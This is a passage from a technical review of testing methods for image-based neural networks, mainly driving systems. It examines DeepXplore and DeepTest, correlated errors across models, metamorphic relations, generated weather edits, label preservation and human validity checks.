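Here x is the image, F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to the shared answer, and f_n(x) is the output of the chosen unused neuron. The first term is large when the other networks still give the shared answer a high probability, and the second, which is subtracted, is small when network j gives it a low one. λ₁ sets the weight on pushing network j away from the shared answer, and λ₂ sets the weight on activating the neuron. Pei and colleagues used λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1 for the driving networks.

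Suppose three networks that sort pictures into cars and faces give a picture of a car probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for "car". DeepXplore picks the third network, and the unused neuron outputs zero. The objective is 0.95 + 0.90 − 0.92 = 0.93. After DeepXplore changes the image, the probabilities are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.40 and the neuron outputs 0.5, which raises the objective to 1.40. The third network now classifies the picture as a face, so the search stops.

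Each step follows the gradient, as in training, but training adjusts the weights for a fixed set of images, whereas DeepXplore leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image:

new image = old image + s × (gradient of the objective)

where s is the step size. Left to itself, this would change each pixel separately and produce something no camera would record. Pei and colleagues therefore restrict the changes. Under the lighting constraint, DeepXplore may only brighten or darken every pixel by the same amount, depending on the average of the gradient. Another constraint confines the changes to one small rectangle, as if something were blocking part of the lens, and a third allows only tiny patches that get darker, like specks of dirt. For Android apps, DeepXplore may only add entries to the file that describes the app, which leaves its code intact. (Whether an altered image still has the same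 right answer is a separate problem.)

### What the differences count

DeepXplore used 2,000 seeds per run and found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 difference-inducing inputs for the three driving networks. Pei and colleagues had reported accuracy above 99.9% for these networks, calculated as one minus the mean squared error. The counts for the other networks ranged from 789 for a detector of malicious PDF files to 2,000 for each of the three Android classifiers. Finding one input took about a second on average on a laptop.

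For most seeds, a search designed to make the driving networks disagree succeeded. This doesn't mean that the networks fail 86% to 97% of the time. Many of the inputs may also exploit the same weakness, so they can't be counted as 1,720 separate faults. Pei and colleagues themselves say that the number of differences is a poor measure of quality for image tasks, because a tester can produce as many as desired by slightly altering an input that already causes one.

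They call the inputs erroneous behaviours, but don't report having people check how many were errors. Some clearly are, as when a network correctly steers left round a bend but turns right and into the guardrail when the picture is slightly darker. The network that changes its answer is wrong if the networks were right about the seed and the change in lighting doesn't affect the right answer. But the seeds have no labels, so the networks may all have made the same mistake on the seed, in which case the one that changes its answer may be the only one that is now right.

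The coverage term had a modest effect. Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on 2,000 handwritten digits with the term switched off (λ₂ = 0) and on (λ₂ = 1), and repeated this three times:

| Run | Neuron coverage | Average distance from the seed | Differences found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 237.9 → 283.3 | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 194.6 → 253.2 | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 170.8 → 182.7 | 734 → 658 |

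Coverage rose by just over one percentage point, and the number of differences fell by 10% to 14%. The distance between each new picture and its seed grew by 7% to 30%, and Pei and colleagues conclude from this that the inputs became more diverse. But this distance doesn't measure how much the new pictures differed from one another. DeepXplore could also only change the lighting in this experiment, so a larger distance mostly means a bigger change in brightness. The increase is therefore rather weak evidence that the term helps to find different kinds of fault.

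### Letting the majority supply the label

With three or more networks, a tester can take the majority's answer as the label. Pei and colleagues added 100 inputs labelled this way to the 60,000 images used to train three networks that classify digits, then trained the networks for five more passes through the data. Accuracy improved by 1% to 3% more than when they added 100 random or adversarial images instead.

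This experiment didn't involve driving, and the size of the gain is puzzling. The three classifiers already got 98.3% to 99.0% of the ordinary test digits right, so none could gain more than 1.7 points on those digits. A 3% advantage must mean either that the other images made the networks worse or that the test was different.

Retraining on generated inputs doesn't always help in the way a tester wants. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*, point out that DeepXplore and several later tools measured the gain as accuracy on a validation set, not as resistance to adversarial changes. They also cite studies that found little connection between tests generated with neuron coverage measures and this resistance, or how much it improved after retraining. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, retrained image classifiers on altered pictures that kept the label of their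 seed. Accuracy rose by an average of 77.5 percentage points on unseen altered pictures, but fell by 0.37 points on the original test set.

Disagreement can also expose bad labels. Pei and colleagues trained two digit classifiers, one on clean labels and one on data in which 30% of the nines were labelled "1". They then generated images that the first network classified as 9 and the second as 1, and searched the training data for the most similar images. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled nines. However, the method relied on a network trained on clean labels, and a developer who already had those would have little need for it.

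### How much a vote can be trusted

Voting assumes that most of the networks are usually right. Suppose each of three networks answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two networks are wrong is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7%. But the result depends on how the errors overlap:

| How the errors fall | Majority wrong | All three wrong, so no disagreement |
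|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| Always on the same inputs | 5% | 5% |
| Always in pairs | 7.5% | 0% |

If the networks all make the same errors, the vote is no better than a single network, and comparing the networks finds no errors. If errors always occur in exactly two networks at once, comparison finds every error, but the vote picks the wrong answer each time and so is less reliable than a single network.

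The 0.7% is also too optimistic for DeepXplore, because it is an average over all inputs, including the many on which the networks agree. DeepXplore keeps only the inputs on which they disagree. With independent errors, that happens for 14.25% of inputs, and the majority is wrong in 0.7125% of all inputs while one network dissents. So among the disputed inputs, the majority is wrong

0.7125 ÷ 14.25 = 5%

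of the time. About five of the 100 extra training images would have the wrong label, even under the most favourable of the three assumptions. The real number could well be higher, because DeepXplore deliberately looks for images that networks get wrong.

### How often networks make the same mistake

Pei and colleagues acknowledged that DeepXplore can't detect a mistake that all the networks share. They didn't consider this a significant problem in practice, because developers mostly build and train networks independently, so "the odds of all of them making the same mistake is low".

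Nine years later, one of them, Suman Jana, took a less optimistic view in a study of language models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are both wrong on a yes-or-no question:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models are wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and 5% of the time if the better model's errors all coincide with the other's. A correlation of 0.3 gives about 2.5%, five times the independent rate.

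They measured correlations of about this size. They asked 15 language models whether factual claims were true, and on average, a pair of models both accepted about 13% of the false claims. Pairing models from different families, built by different developers, made little difference. When simple classifiers read the answers from the models' internal activity, one type of classifier gave a shared error rate of 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and another gave 8.4% within and 8.9% across.

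In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) found something similar with object detectors. They ran the networks on 2,000 images of traffic from a driving simulator and compared the results with the simulator's record of where every object was. A single detector was wrong about 19.4% of objects, counting false alarms. Two detectors of different design were both wrong about 9.6%, all three of a set of three about 6.8%, and all five of a set of five about 4.4%.

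Adding detectors therefore helps, but much less than it would if their errors were independent. The error rates of the first two detectors add up to about 37%, so with independent errors, both would be wrong on at most 3.4% of objects. The measured share is nearly three times as high. A majority vote of four detectors got an average precision of 60.9 out of 100, slightly above the best single detector's 58.8, but a vote of all five got only 55.9.

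Networks can also share errors because the inputs are ambiguous. Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Architectures, One Error*, trained ten very different classifiers to recognise land cover in an aerial image and tested them on 39,191 pixels. All ten misclassified the same 1,156 pixels in every one of five training runs. If each had misclassified a random third of the pixels, the expected number misclassified by all ten would have been less than one. Most of the shared errors confused one particular class with another of similar colour. An eleventh network trained on the same data would probably have made the same mistake.

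The three steering networks in DeepXplore may have this problem. All three are variants of one Nvidia design and trained on the same Udacity footage, so they may all have learned to follow the car in front. They would then agree even when following a turning car off the road. Shared labels can cause the same problem, since networks trained on KITTI's labels are likely to agree that its unlabelled distant cars aren't there.

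More accurate networks may not solve this problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two language models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of tests and 60% on another, about double the rate expected by chance. The overlap was greater for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. The total number of shared errors can still fall, because better models make fewer mistakes.

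Voting may still be worthwhile because it protects a developer who doesn't know which network is best, and finding that out usually takes labels. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that single programs written by AI agents failed an average of 387 tests, while majority votes of three programs failed 131, although the failures were not independent. Over half of the single programs had no failures, so voting couldn't have beaten the best of them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compares voting with the best single model rather than an average one, and found that a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model was right 90.5% of the time.

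### Networks that are too similar, or hard to get

Differential testing needs at least two networks for the same task, and DeepXplore also needs their weights to compute gradients. Pei and colleagues argue that this is rarely a problem, since developers often train several versions of a network anyway. But such versions are likely to share training data, and a car maker is unlikely to get a competitor's weights.

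Searching for disagreements is slow if the networks are too similar. Pei and colleagues trained near-copies of a small digit classifier and counted the steps DeepXplore needed to find a first disagreement with the original. When the training sets differed by only one of 60,000 images, it found none within 1,000 steps. When they differed by 100 images, it took 616 steps on average, and with 10,000 images, 257. Changes to the architecture had a much stronger effect, and one extra filter per layer reduced the number to 70.

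Nagao and Machida's results also support comparing networks of different designs, though not in every case. YOLOv8n and another YOLO detector both got 14.5% to 15.6% of objects wrong, whereas YOLOv8n and FCOS, which has a different design, both got only 7.8% wrong. But the figure was 15.3% for YOLOv8n and SSD, which also differ in design. SSD had the lowest average precision of the five detectors in the main experiment, so it probably made more errors of every kind.

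If the partner network is weak, most of the disagreements will be its own mistakes, and someone testing the better network has to sort through them. Developers who compare a driving system before and after an update have good reason to look at every difference, because an update can make the system worse in unexpected ways. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) combines differential testing with required relations between outputs for this purpose. However, the old and new versions may be so alike that they share many faults.

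### When both answers are acceptable

If two networks disagree about whether a picture shows a car, one of them is wrong, but they may steer differently and both drive well. For example, one might pass a parked van early and the other late. Rao and colleagues found about 27 acceptable paths per scene.

Two networks almost never output identical steering angles, so the tester must also decide how large a difference counts as a disagreement. Pei and colleagues define a difference in terms of classes and give no threshold for angles. Suppose any angle within 2 degrees of the ideal one is acceptable. Two acceptable angles can then be 4 degrees apart, so a threshold below 4 degrees will cause false alarms. But with a threshold of 4 degrees, a network that is 6 degrees off will pass if the other is 2 degrees off in the same direction. A tester who wants to avoid all false alarms will therefore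 miss some large errors.

Voting is harder still, because three networks will usually give three different angles, leaving no majority. Averaging the angles can be dangerous, because if one network steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, a car that follows the average drives straight into it.

Classes can also be ambiguous. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites work showing that when annotators genuinely disagree, there is no single correct label to measure a network against. Disagreement between networks on such inputs may only reflect the same ambiguity.

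### Estimating accuracy without labels

Disagreement can also help estimate how often a network is wrong overall, without identifying the individual errors. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained the same architecture twice on the same data, with different random choices during training. The share of unlabelled test inputs on which the two networks disagreed was close to each network's error rate.

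They explain this through calibration. Imagine training the same network many times, and take the inputs for which 80% of the networks answer "car" and 20% "lorry". If the networks are well calibrated as a group, 80% of these pictures do show cars. Two networks picked at random disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of them. One network picked at random is wrong on

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

as well. But if only half of the pictures show cars, a network is wrong on 50% of them and the disagreement rate is still 32%.

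Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when a developer most needs the estimate. Checking the calibration on new data also requires labels. The method may save a lot of labelling on inputs similar to the training data, but it is least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, such as scenes in fog or snow if the network has trained on neither.

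Disagreement ignores uncertainty that the networks share, which is useful for finding individual errors. Five networks that all answer "pedestrian" with a probability of 55% agree with one another, but if that probability is accurate, the answer is wrong 45% of the time. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) compared two ways of choosing 10% of cases for review in a simulation. In all 40 settings, picking the cases with the most disagreement caught fewer errors than picking those where the networks' averaged prediction was most uncertain, by 13 to 65 percentage points.

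### Disagreement in recent test generators

Researchers still build test generators around disagreement. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, June 2026) presents LATTE, which needs only the networks' answers, not their weights. LATTE compresses a seed image into a short code, moves that code part of the way towards the code of an image from another class, and turns the result back into a picture. If two networks give different answers for the new picture, LATTE counts a failure.

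With 10,000 generated pictures per dataset, LATTE found 2,756 disagreements on handwritten digits, 4,726 on pictures of clothing and 4,991 on house numbers. An earlier generator, CIT4DNN, found 718, 2,696 and 2,463. The two digit classifiers each get about 99% of ordinary digits right, but they disagreed on more than a quarter of the generated ones. However, a picture partway between an 8 and a 3 may not have a right answer. Duan and colleagues recommend the method for cases where labels are ambiguous or missing. When testing single networks, they measured how far the pictures had drifted from their seeds, but they did not do so in this comparison. The counts therefore show that LATTE is good at producing disagreements, but they are much weaker evidence of how many of those disagreements are mistakes.

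Other generators don't use a second network. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) compares a network's answer on the altered image with its own answer on the seed, and LATTE has a mode that does the same. Both papers describe a changed answer as a sign of instability, not proof of an error, which is more cautious than the language Pei and colleagues used in 2017. Vekariya and colleagues start only with seeds that the network classifies correctly, and count a failure when its answer on the altered image differs from the seed's human label. Their method can detect a mistake that every other network would share, as long as the alteration hasn't changed the right answer.

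## Can an altered image keep the label of the original?

If a driver steered 4 degrees to the left at some point on a sunny day, a car at the same point in light rain should also steer about 4 degrees to the left, because the road bends the same way. A tester who has the sunny picture and its recorded angle can therefore add rain with software and keep the angle as the label. This produces a rainy test image without anyone having to drive in the rain or label the new picture.

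"Rain should hardly change the steering angle" is a metamorphic relation, a statement of how the output should change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the input in a known way. Software testers use such relations when they can't look up the right answer. For example, a tester may not know the length of the shortest route from A to B, but if all the streets are two-way, a route planner should find the same length from B to A. In other relations, the output should change. A car should slow down in heavy rain, so the speed a network outputs should be lower for the rainy picture than for the sunny one.

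A tester who only compares the network's outputs for the original and altered images needs no label. If the outputs differ when they should match, at least one is wrong, and a label for the original helps to show which. This assumes label preservation, meaning that the correct label for the original is also correct for the altered image.

### How DeepTest alters pictures

Tian, Pei and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, tried the idea on three steering networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had come second, third and sixth in Udacity's self-driving challenge. Their tool, also called DeepTest, alters images in nine ways. It changes the brightness by adding a constant to every pixel, and the contrast by multiplying every pixel by a constant. It can also blur the image, or shift, enlarge, slant or rotate it as if the camera had moved. It adds fog and rain using Photoshop filters.

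DeepTest can also combine alterations, using a search guided by neuron coverage:

1. It takes a seed image and picks two alterations at random, each with a random strength.
2. It applies both and runs the network on the result.
3. If the new picture activates neurons that no earlier picture did, DeepTest keeps it, adds it to the seeds, and gives the two successful alterations priority in its next attempts.
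4. If not, it counts a failed attempt, and moves on to another seed after a set number of these.

The search produced 254 pictures for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo from 100 seeds. Coverage rose from 46% to 88% in the part of Chauffeur that processes images, but higher coverage is poor evidence that a test finds more faults. Because each successful picture becomes a seed, DeepTest can also rotate a picture, blur it and then rotate it again. Each step may be small, but the search doesn't limit the total change.

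### How much error to allow

Steering angles need a tolerance here too, and Tian and colleagues base it on the errors that the network makes on unaltered pictures:

(recorded angle − angle for the altered picture)² ≤ λ × MSE

MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and the tester chooses λ. A picture that violates the inequality counts as an error.

Suppose a network is typically 2.5 degrees off on ordinary pictures. On the scale that Tian and colleagues use, 1 means 25 degrees, so the typical error is 0.1 and the MSE is 0.01. The driver steered 4 degrees to the left, and the network answers 5 degrees for the sunny picture and 9 degrees for the rainy one. The error in the rain is 5 degrees, or 0.2 on the scale, which gives 0.04 when squared. The verdict depends on λ:

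| λ | Largest error allowed | Answer of 9 degrees (5 off) | Answer of 7 degrees (3 off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 degrees | error | error |
| 3 | 4.3 degrees | error | pass |
| 5 | 5.6 degrees | pass | pass |

λ = 1 causes a false alarm if steering at 7 degrees also takes the car safely round the bend, and λ = 5 misses a fault if steering at 9 degrees takes the car over the centre line.

The formula compares the network's output for the altered image with the recorded angle, and ignores its output for the original image. So every original image needs a label, and a network that outputs 10 degrees in both sun and rain fails the test if that is too far from the recorded angle, even though the rain made no difference. The tolerance also grows with the network's mean squared error (MSE). Tian and colleagues measured an MSE of 0.10 for Epoch and 0.05 for Rambo, so Epoch's output can be 1.4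 times as far from the recorded angle before it counts as an error.

The published MSE figures are probably root mean square errors. If Chauffeur's 0.06 were an MSE, its typical error would be about 0.24, or 6 degrees. That is worse than the 0.19 that Du and colleagues considered hardly better than always driving straight ahead, yet Chauffeur came third in the competition. If 0.06 is a root mean square error, Chauffeur's typical error is 1.5 degrees. With λ = 5, the tolerance is then 3.4 degrees if the formula used the square of 0.06, and 13.7 degrees if it used 0.06 itself. Front wheels held 13.7 degrees off course would take a car out of its lane within about five metres, so the tolerance may have hidden some serious faults.

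### Thousands of errors, mostly in fog

Some alterations change the right answer. When DeepTest rotates a picture by 30 degrees, nobody can tell what the steering angle should be without looking at the result. For the seven simple alterations (all except fog and rain), Tian and colleagues therefore counted errors only for alterations and strengths at which the network's MSE stayed within 0.03 of its MSE on the originals. This filter removes extreme rotations, but also any alteration that the network consistently handles badly. If slightly darkening a picture ruined every answer, DeepTest would report no errors for darkness.

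They did not filter fog, rain or the combined alterations. The totals for the three networks were:

| λ | Simple alterations | Fog | Rain | Combined by the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

Tian and colleagues used λ = 5 for their main result of 6,339 errors. Raising λ from 1 to 5 removes 99% of the errors from simple alterations but only half of those in fog, so most errors from the simple alterations were close to the tolerance.

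Rambo in fog accounts for 4,112 of the 6,339 errors DeepTest reported, or 65%. Rambo works from the differences between consecutive frames, which fog probably makes smaller, so these errors may all come from a single weakness. Finding it is still useful, and the ordinary Udacity test couldn't have revealed it because its footage was all sunny.

Tian and colleagues then looked through the reported errors and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms. The share was 8% for simple alterations, 6% for combined ones, 3% for rain and under 1% for fog. They describe this check as subjective and approximate. They checked only the reported errors, so they could not estimate how many faults the tolerance caused the test to miss.

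They also retrained Epoch with about two thirds of the foggy and rainy pictures added to its training data. On the remaining third, its error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. The improvement would probably be smaller on new roads, because they split the pictures at random, so many test frames must have had near-identical neighbours in the training set.

### From filters to generated weather

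A filter can draw streaks of rain over a photograph, but real rain also makes the road shine and leaves puddles. Later tools use generative networks, which can redraw the whole scene. The 2018 tool DeepRoad uses a network called UNIT to turn sunny driving pictures into foggy or snowy ones, according to *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024).

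Networks of this type learn from two separate collections of pictures, such as sunny roads and snowy roads, so nobody has to photograph the same road in both conditions. They are trained so that a sunny picture turned snowy and back should match the original, which discourages them from moving the road. However, the tester has to collect pictures of each new kind of weather and train the network on them. DeepRoad also tests the driving network one picture at a time, so it doesn't show whether an error would take the car off the road.

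Baresi and colleagues tried to solve both problems with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until they have a picture that fits a written description. These models have already been trained on large, general image collections and can draw a desert or a dust storm on request. They edited frames from a driving simulator, and each edit had to preserve the shape of the road. To check this, a separate network marked the road pixels in the original and edited pictures, and software discarded the edit if the similarity between the two marked areas was below 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

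A diffusion model takes one to two seconds to edit a frame, so Baresi and colleagues trained small networks to imitate its edits in about 12 milliseconds. These networks edited the frames while the simulated car was driving. The steering network received frames showing a desert or a forest, but the simulator moved the car along the original road and recorded whether it left the lane or hit something. The frames needed no steering labels, as long as the edits did not move the road.

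Four steering networks drove in nine conditions, with three ways of editing. Adding up the detailed results gives 600 failures:

| Way of editing | What the model may redraw | Edits that failed the road check | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | everything | about 48% | 411 |
| Inpainting | everything except the road | under 1% | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | everything, guided by the edges in the original | 12% | 92 |

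The same networks failed 31 times in the simulator's own weather and lighting, hence the paper's figure of 20 times more failures. But over two thirds of the 600 failures come from editing by written instruction, the method whose pictures people rated least realistic. Baresi and colleagues accept that unrealistic pictures may have misled the networks. The 189 failures from the other two methods are better evidence of faults that could matter on a real road.

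Baresi and colleagues also asked people whether the road was the same in 108 pairs of original and edited pictures. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs. The automatic check had wrongly accepted 3 of these 87, which the paper reports as a 3% error rate. However, people judged only 23 of the 87 edits invalid, so the check missed 13% of the invalid edits. It also rejected 16 of the 64 valid ones. These rejections waste computing time but do less harm, because the software can generate another picture.

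### When the right answer changes too

Baresi and colleagues excluded rain and snow from their conditions because a slippery road can require different steering. Tian and colleagues had assumed that rain doesn't change the steering angle, and DeepRoad's snow pictures presumably rely on the same assumption.

Whether the assumption holds depends on the kind of label. At moderate speeds, the steering angle depends mostly on the shape of the road, so light rain makes little difference. The right speed changes in heavy rain and in fog, where drivers should be able to stop within the distance they can see, so a speed recorded on a sunny day would be a wrong label in either. A box around a car stays correct in any weather while the car is visible, but in thick fog the right label for some pixels may be "can't tell", which is why the ACDC annotators left them blank.

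Moving the camera is more likely to make the original label wrong than changing the weather is. If a tester shifts a picture sideways, the car appears off-centre in its lane, and a good driver would steer back towards the middle. One of the false alarms Tian and colleagues show is a picture shifted by 50 pixels.

For a test in city traffic, Baresi and colleagues applied their check separately to pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights, again with a threshold of 0.9. The check could still pass a picture in which the edit has erased a pedestrian. Suppose the score works like intersection over union, and a picture shows a nearby pedestrian covering 2,000 pixels and a distant one covering 100. If the edit erases the distant one, the score is 2,000 ÷ 2,100, or about 0.95, and the picture passes.

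Comparing shapes wouldn't reveal that a traffic light had changed colour either. In this test, a driving system called InterFuser ran 25 red lights in the redrawn scenes and none in the original ones. The diffusion model had left the lights untouched, but the small network that imitates it redraws the whole picture. To be sure these were InterFuser's mistakes, somebody would have to check that the lights were still red in the pictures it received.

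### Looser labels

One way to reduce this problem is to use a label that stays correct under more changes. In *SEFAR* (August 2026), Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues tested a driving network against rules based on Virginia's driving code. One rule is that the car must not accelerate if another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in the same lane. "Don't accelerate" is right whether the vehicle is a car or a truck, in sun or rain, so an edit only has to keep a vehicle there. But such a rule can't detect a network that brakes far too late.

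SeFaR changes one feature at a time, such as the background or the colour of the vehicle ahead. An image-editing model makes ten versions of each of 100 pictures. When the network breaks the rule, a second model describes how the edited picture differs from the original. Software groups these descriptions, and the next round tests a more specific feature, such as green vehicles instead of any change of colour. SeFaR identified teal as a problem colour this way, although nobody had listed it beforehand.

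To check the edits, Mozumder and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise whether the condition of each rule still held. According to the classifiers, it did in 91.3% of the driving pictures. The classifiers were right 94.5% of the time on average, so they probably rejected some good edits and accepted some bad ones.

Painting the vehicle ahead green caused more failures than any other single change to it. The network broke the rule in 39.7% of tests with green paint, compared with 11.3% for blue. This is convincing evidence that the network learned a wrong rule, since the vehicle's colour is irrelevant to whether to accelerate.

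Another rule is that a car in the leftmost lane, outside an intersection, must not steer left. The network broke this rule in about 90% of tests when the editing model changed the background. This result is hard to interpret because the network was trained on simulator images, and a redrawn background may differ from those in drawing style as well as scenery. The failure rate was lower for more specific changes, such as lighting (29.1%) and traffic-light poles (26.7%). But a new traffic-light pole can make a stretch of road look like an intersection, where the rule doesn't apply. A useful control for drawing style would be to have the editing model redraw each picture without changing its content, and count how often the network breaks the rule.

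### What people see in the altered pictures

None of these driving studies had people check more than a sample of the altered pictures. The most thorough human check covers simpler images. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, showed the output of five test generators to 220 people hired online. Each generator made 100 handwritten digits, 100 house numbers and 20 photographs, except DeepJanus, which made no photographs. The seeds all showed either a 5 or a pizza.

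Two people labelled each picture or said that it showed nothing of the right kind. Riccio and Tonella call a picture valid if people can recognise it as the right kind of thing, such as a digit, even if it is no longer the original digit. They left out pictures on which the two people disagreed about validity, which were about a quarter to a third of the house numbers. Each cell of the table gives the share of pictures that were valid, then the share of those valid pictures that kept the seed's label.

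| Generator | What it alters | Digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | pixels | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | pixels, very slightly | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| SINVAD | a compressed code for the picture | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | values inside an image generator | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | the outline of the digit | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

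SINVAD's house numbers show most clearly that an altered image can lose its original label. People recognised 90% of the altered images as house numbers, but read only 9% of those as a 5, the original label. The study had counted every image as an error because the network's output differed from that label. If a generator turns a 5 into a convincing 1 and the network classifies it as a 1, the tool reports an error even though the network is right.

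This problem can get worse as networks improve, because a good network changes its answer mainly when the picture shows something else. Riccio and Tonella cite their earlier work, in which pictures that caused errors were more likely to be invalid when the network was good.

DLFuzz's figure of 50% on house numbers is odd, since its changes are almost invisible. People may have misread some of the originals, which are small and often include part of a neighbouring digit. Having people read the originals as well would show how much of the loss comes from the generators.

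Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the training pictures, and they reject any new picture that the network reconstructs badly. Overall, the validators agreed with people 78% of the time, but they did very poorly in some cases. On DeepXplore's digits, DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 that people considered valid and accepted all 18 that people considered invalid. A slightly grey background was enough to make a digit look unfamiliar. On photographs, both validators accepted everything, including the six pictures that people rejected.

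These validators measure how closely a picture resembles the training data, so they usually miss a changed label. A 5 that has been altered into a perfect 1 still resembles the training data, and it passes. A strict validator will also reject unusual but realistic pictures, which are often the ones a tester most wants.

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) suggests that validity is still a problem with newer image generators. Generated pictures were screened automatically, and people then checked 25 for each setting. With the generator's ordinary settings, they accepted 23 of 25 pictures of clothing, but only 13 of 25 small colour photographs and 11 of 25 digits. Keeping the pictures closer to the generator's average raised the number of accepted digits to 20, but also made the pictures more alike. The number of accepted photographs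 rose only to 17, an increase that could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

By default, LATTE alters a seed picture by moving its code three tenths of the way towards the code of a picture from another class. On ImageNet photographs, this changed the tested network's answer for more than 60% of pictures. Duan and colleagues checked automatically whether the altered pictures had kept their meaning. They used a general image network to turn each original and altered picture into a vector, then measured the distance between the two vectors on a scale where 0 means the same direction.

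For digits, LATTE's average distance was 0.112, only a sixth lower than SINVAD's 0.135, and people in Riccio and Tonella's study read just 58% of SINVAD's valid digits as the original digit. The two studies ran SINVAD under different conditions, so LATTE may well do better than this comparison suggests. But average distance is a poor way to detect a changed label, because a few extra pixels can turn a 3 into an 8.

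### Relations that language models propose

Writing good relations takes time and knowledge of the subject, and language models can now suggest them in seconds. *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a 2026 review by Mughal and Bilal, covers 83 studies in which language models write test oracles, including metamorphic relations, or act as oracles themselves, mostly for ordinary software. Mughal and Bilal argue that an oracle's form matters less than the evidence a tester could cite if somebody challenged its verdict. A tester can check a relation against the written requirement it is based on, but has no such support if the relation comes only from what the model learned in training. Just over half of the studies used no specification. Researchers also judged oracles more often by their resemblance to existing ones than by whether they caught deliberately planted faults.

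For driving, a language model might generate the rule that mirroring a picture should flip the steering angle from left to right. This is correct for the shape of the road, but mirroring also changes which side the car drives on. In a mirrored picture from Germany, the car is on the left, and a network that steers it back to the right breaks the rule for a good reason. Someone who knows about driving has to notice this exception.

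In SeFaR, ChatGPT writes the instructions for the image-editing model, but experts decide which features shouldn't affect the network's behaviour. Mozumder and colleagues give the example of a rule against passing a stopped school bus, which no longer applies if the edit turns the bus into an ordinary car.

Experts can be wrong too, so it would help to check the relations against how people drive. A team that drove the same routes in rain and in clear weather, as the ACDC team did, could record steering and speed and measure how much rain changes each. It could then base the tolerance on differences between human drivers, so that a worse network would not get more room for error.

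### Faults that alterations can't reveal

A steering network that follows the car in front off the road will do so in both the sunny and the rainy picture, so its two answers match and the relation holds. Comparing the answers with the recorded angle would reveal the mistake, but the unaltered picture is enough for that. Altered pictures add evidence of how the network reacts to the alteration itself, such as Rambo's poor performance in fog.

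The seed images also limit what the tester can find. Tian and colleagues made 70,000 pictures from 1,000 Udacity frames by varying the brightness, angle and sharpness of each frame, but none of the pictures would show a level crossing unless one of the original frames did. Riccio and Tonella make the same criticism of generators that alter pixels, which can leave large parts of the possible inputs untested.

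An image-editing model could draw a level crossing into one of the frames, but the recorded label might then be wrong, because the car has to stop if the barrier is down, whatever the original driver did. LATTE has a similar trade-off. When Duan and colleagues moved the codes further towards another class, the network's output changed more often, but the pictures became less like their seeds, which made the old label harder to trust.

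## Can simulators and generative models make test inputs with labels attached?

A simulator can draw a level crossing with its barrier down, even if no camera car ever filmed one, and label everything in the picture. To draw a car, the program needs the car's position, size and direction, so it already has the labels that an annotator would have to work out by looking. But even if the labels are correct, a network that fails on a drawn street might not fail on a real one. When a generative model makes the picture from a written description, the label may also be wrong.

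### Labels from the program that draws the scene

A simulator stores a scene as a list of objects, each with a 3D shape and a position. To produce an image, it works out which object the camera would see at each pixel and gives the pixel that object's colour. If it writes down the object's class instead of the colour, the result is a complete set of pixel labels. Boxes and distances come straight from the list. A car 24 metres ahead of the camera and 7 metres to the left is

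√(24² + 7²) = 25 metres away

in sunshine or in fog. The tester still has to remove the boxes of cars that the fog hides completely, or the labels will have the same fault as KITTI's boxes around hidden objects.

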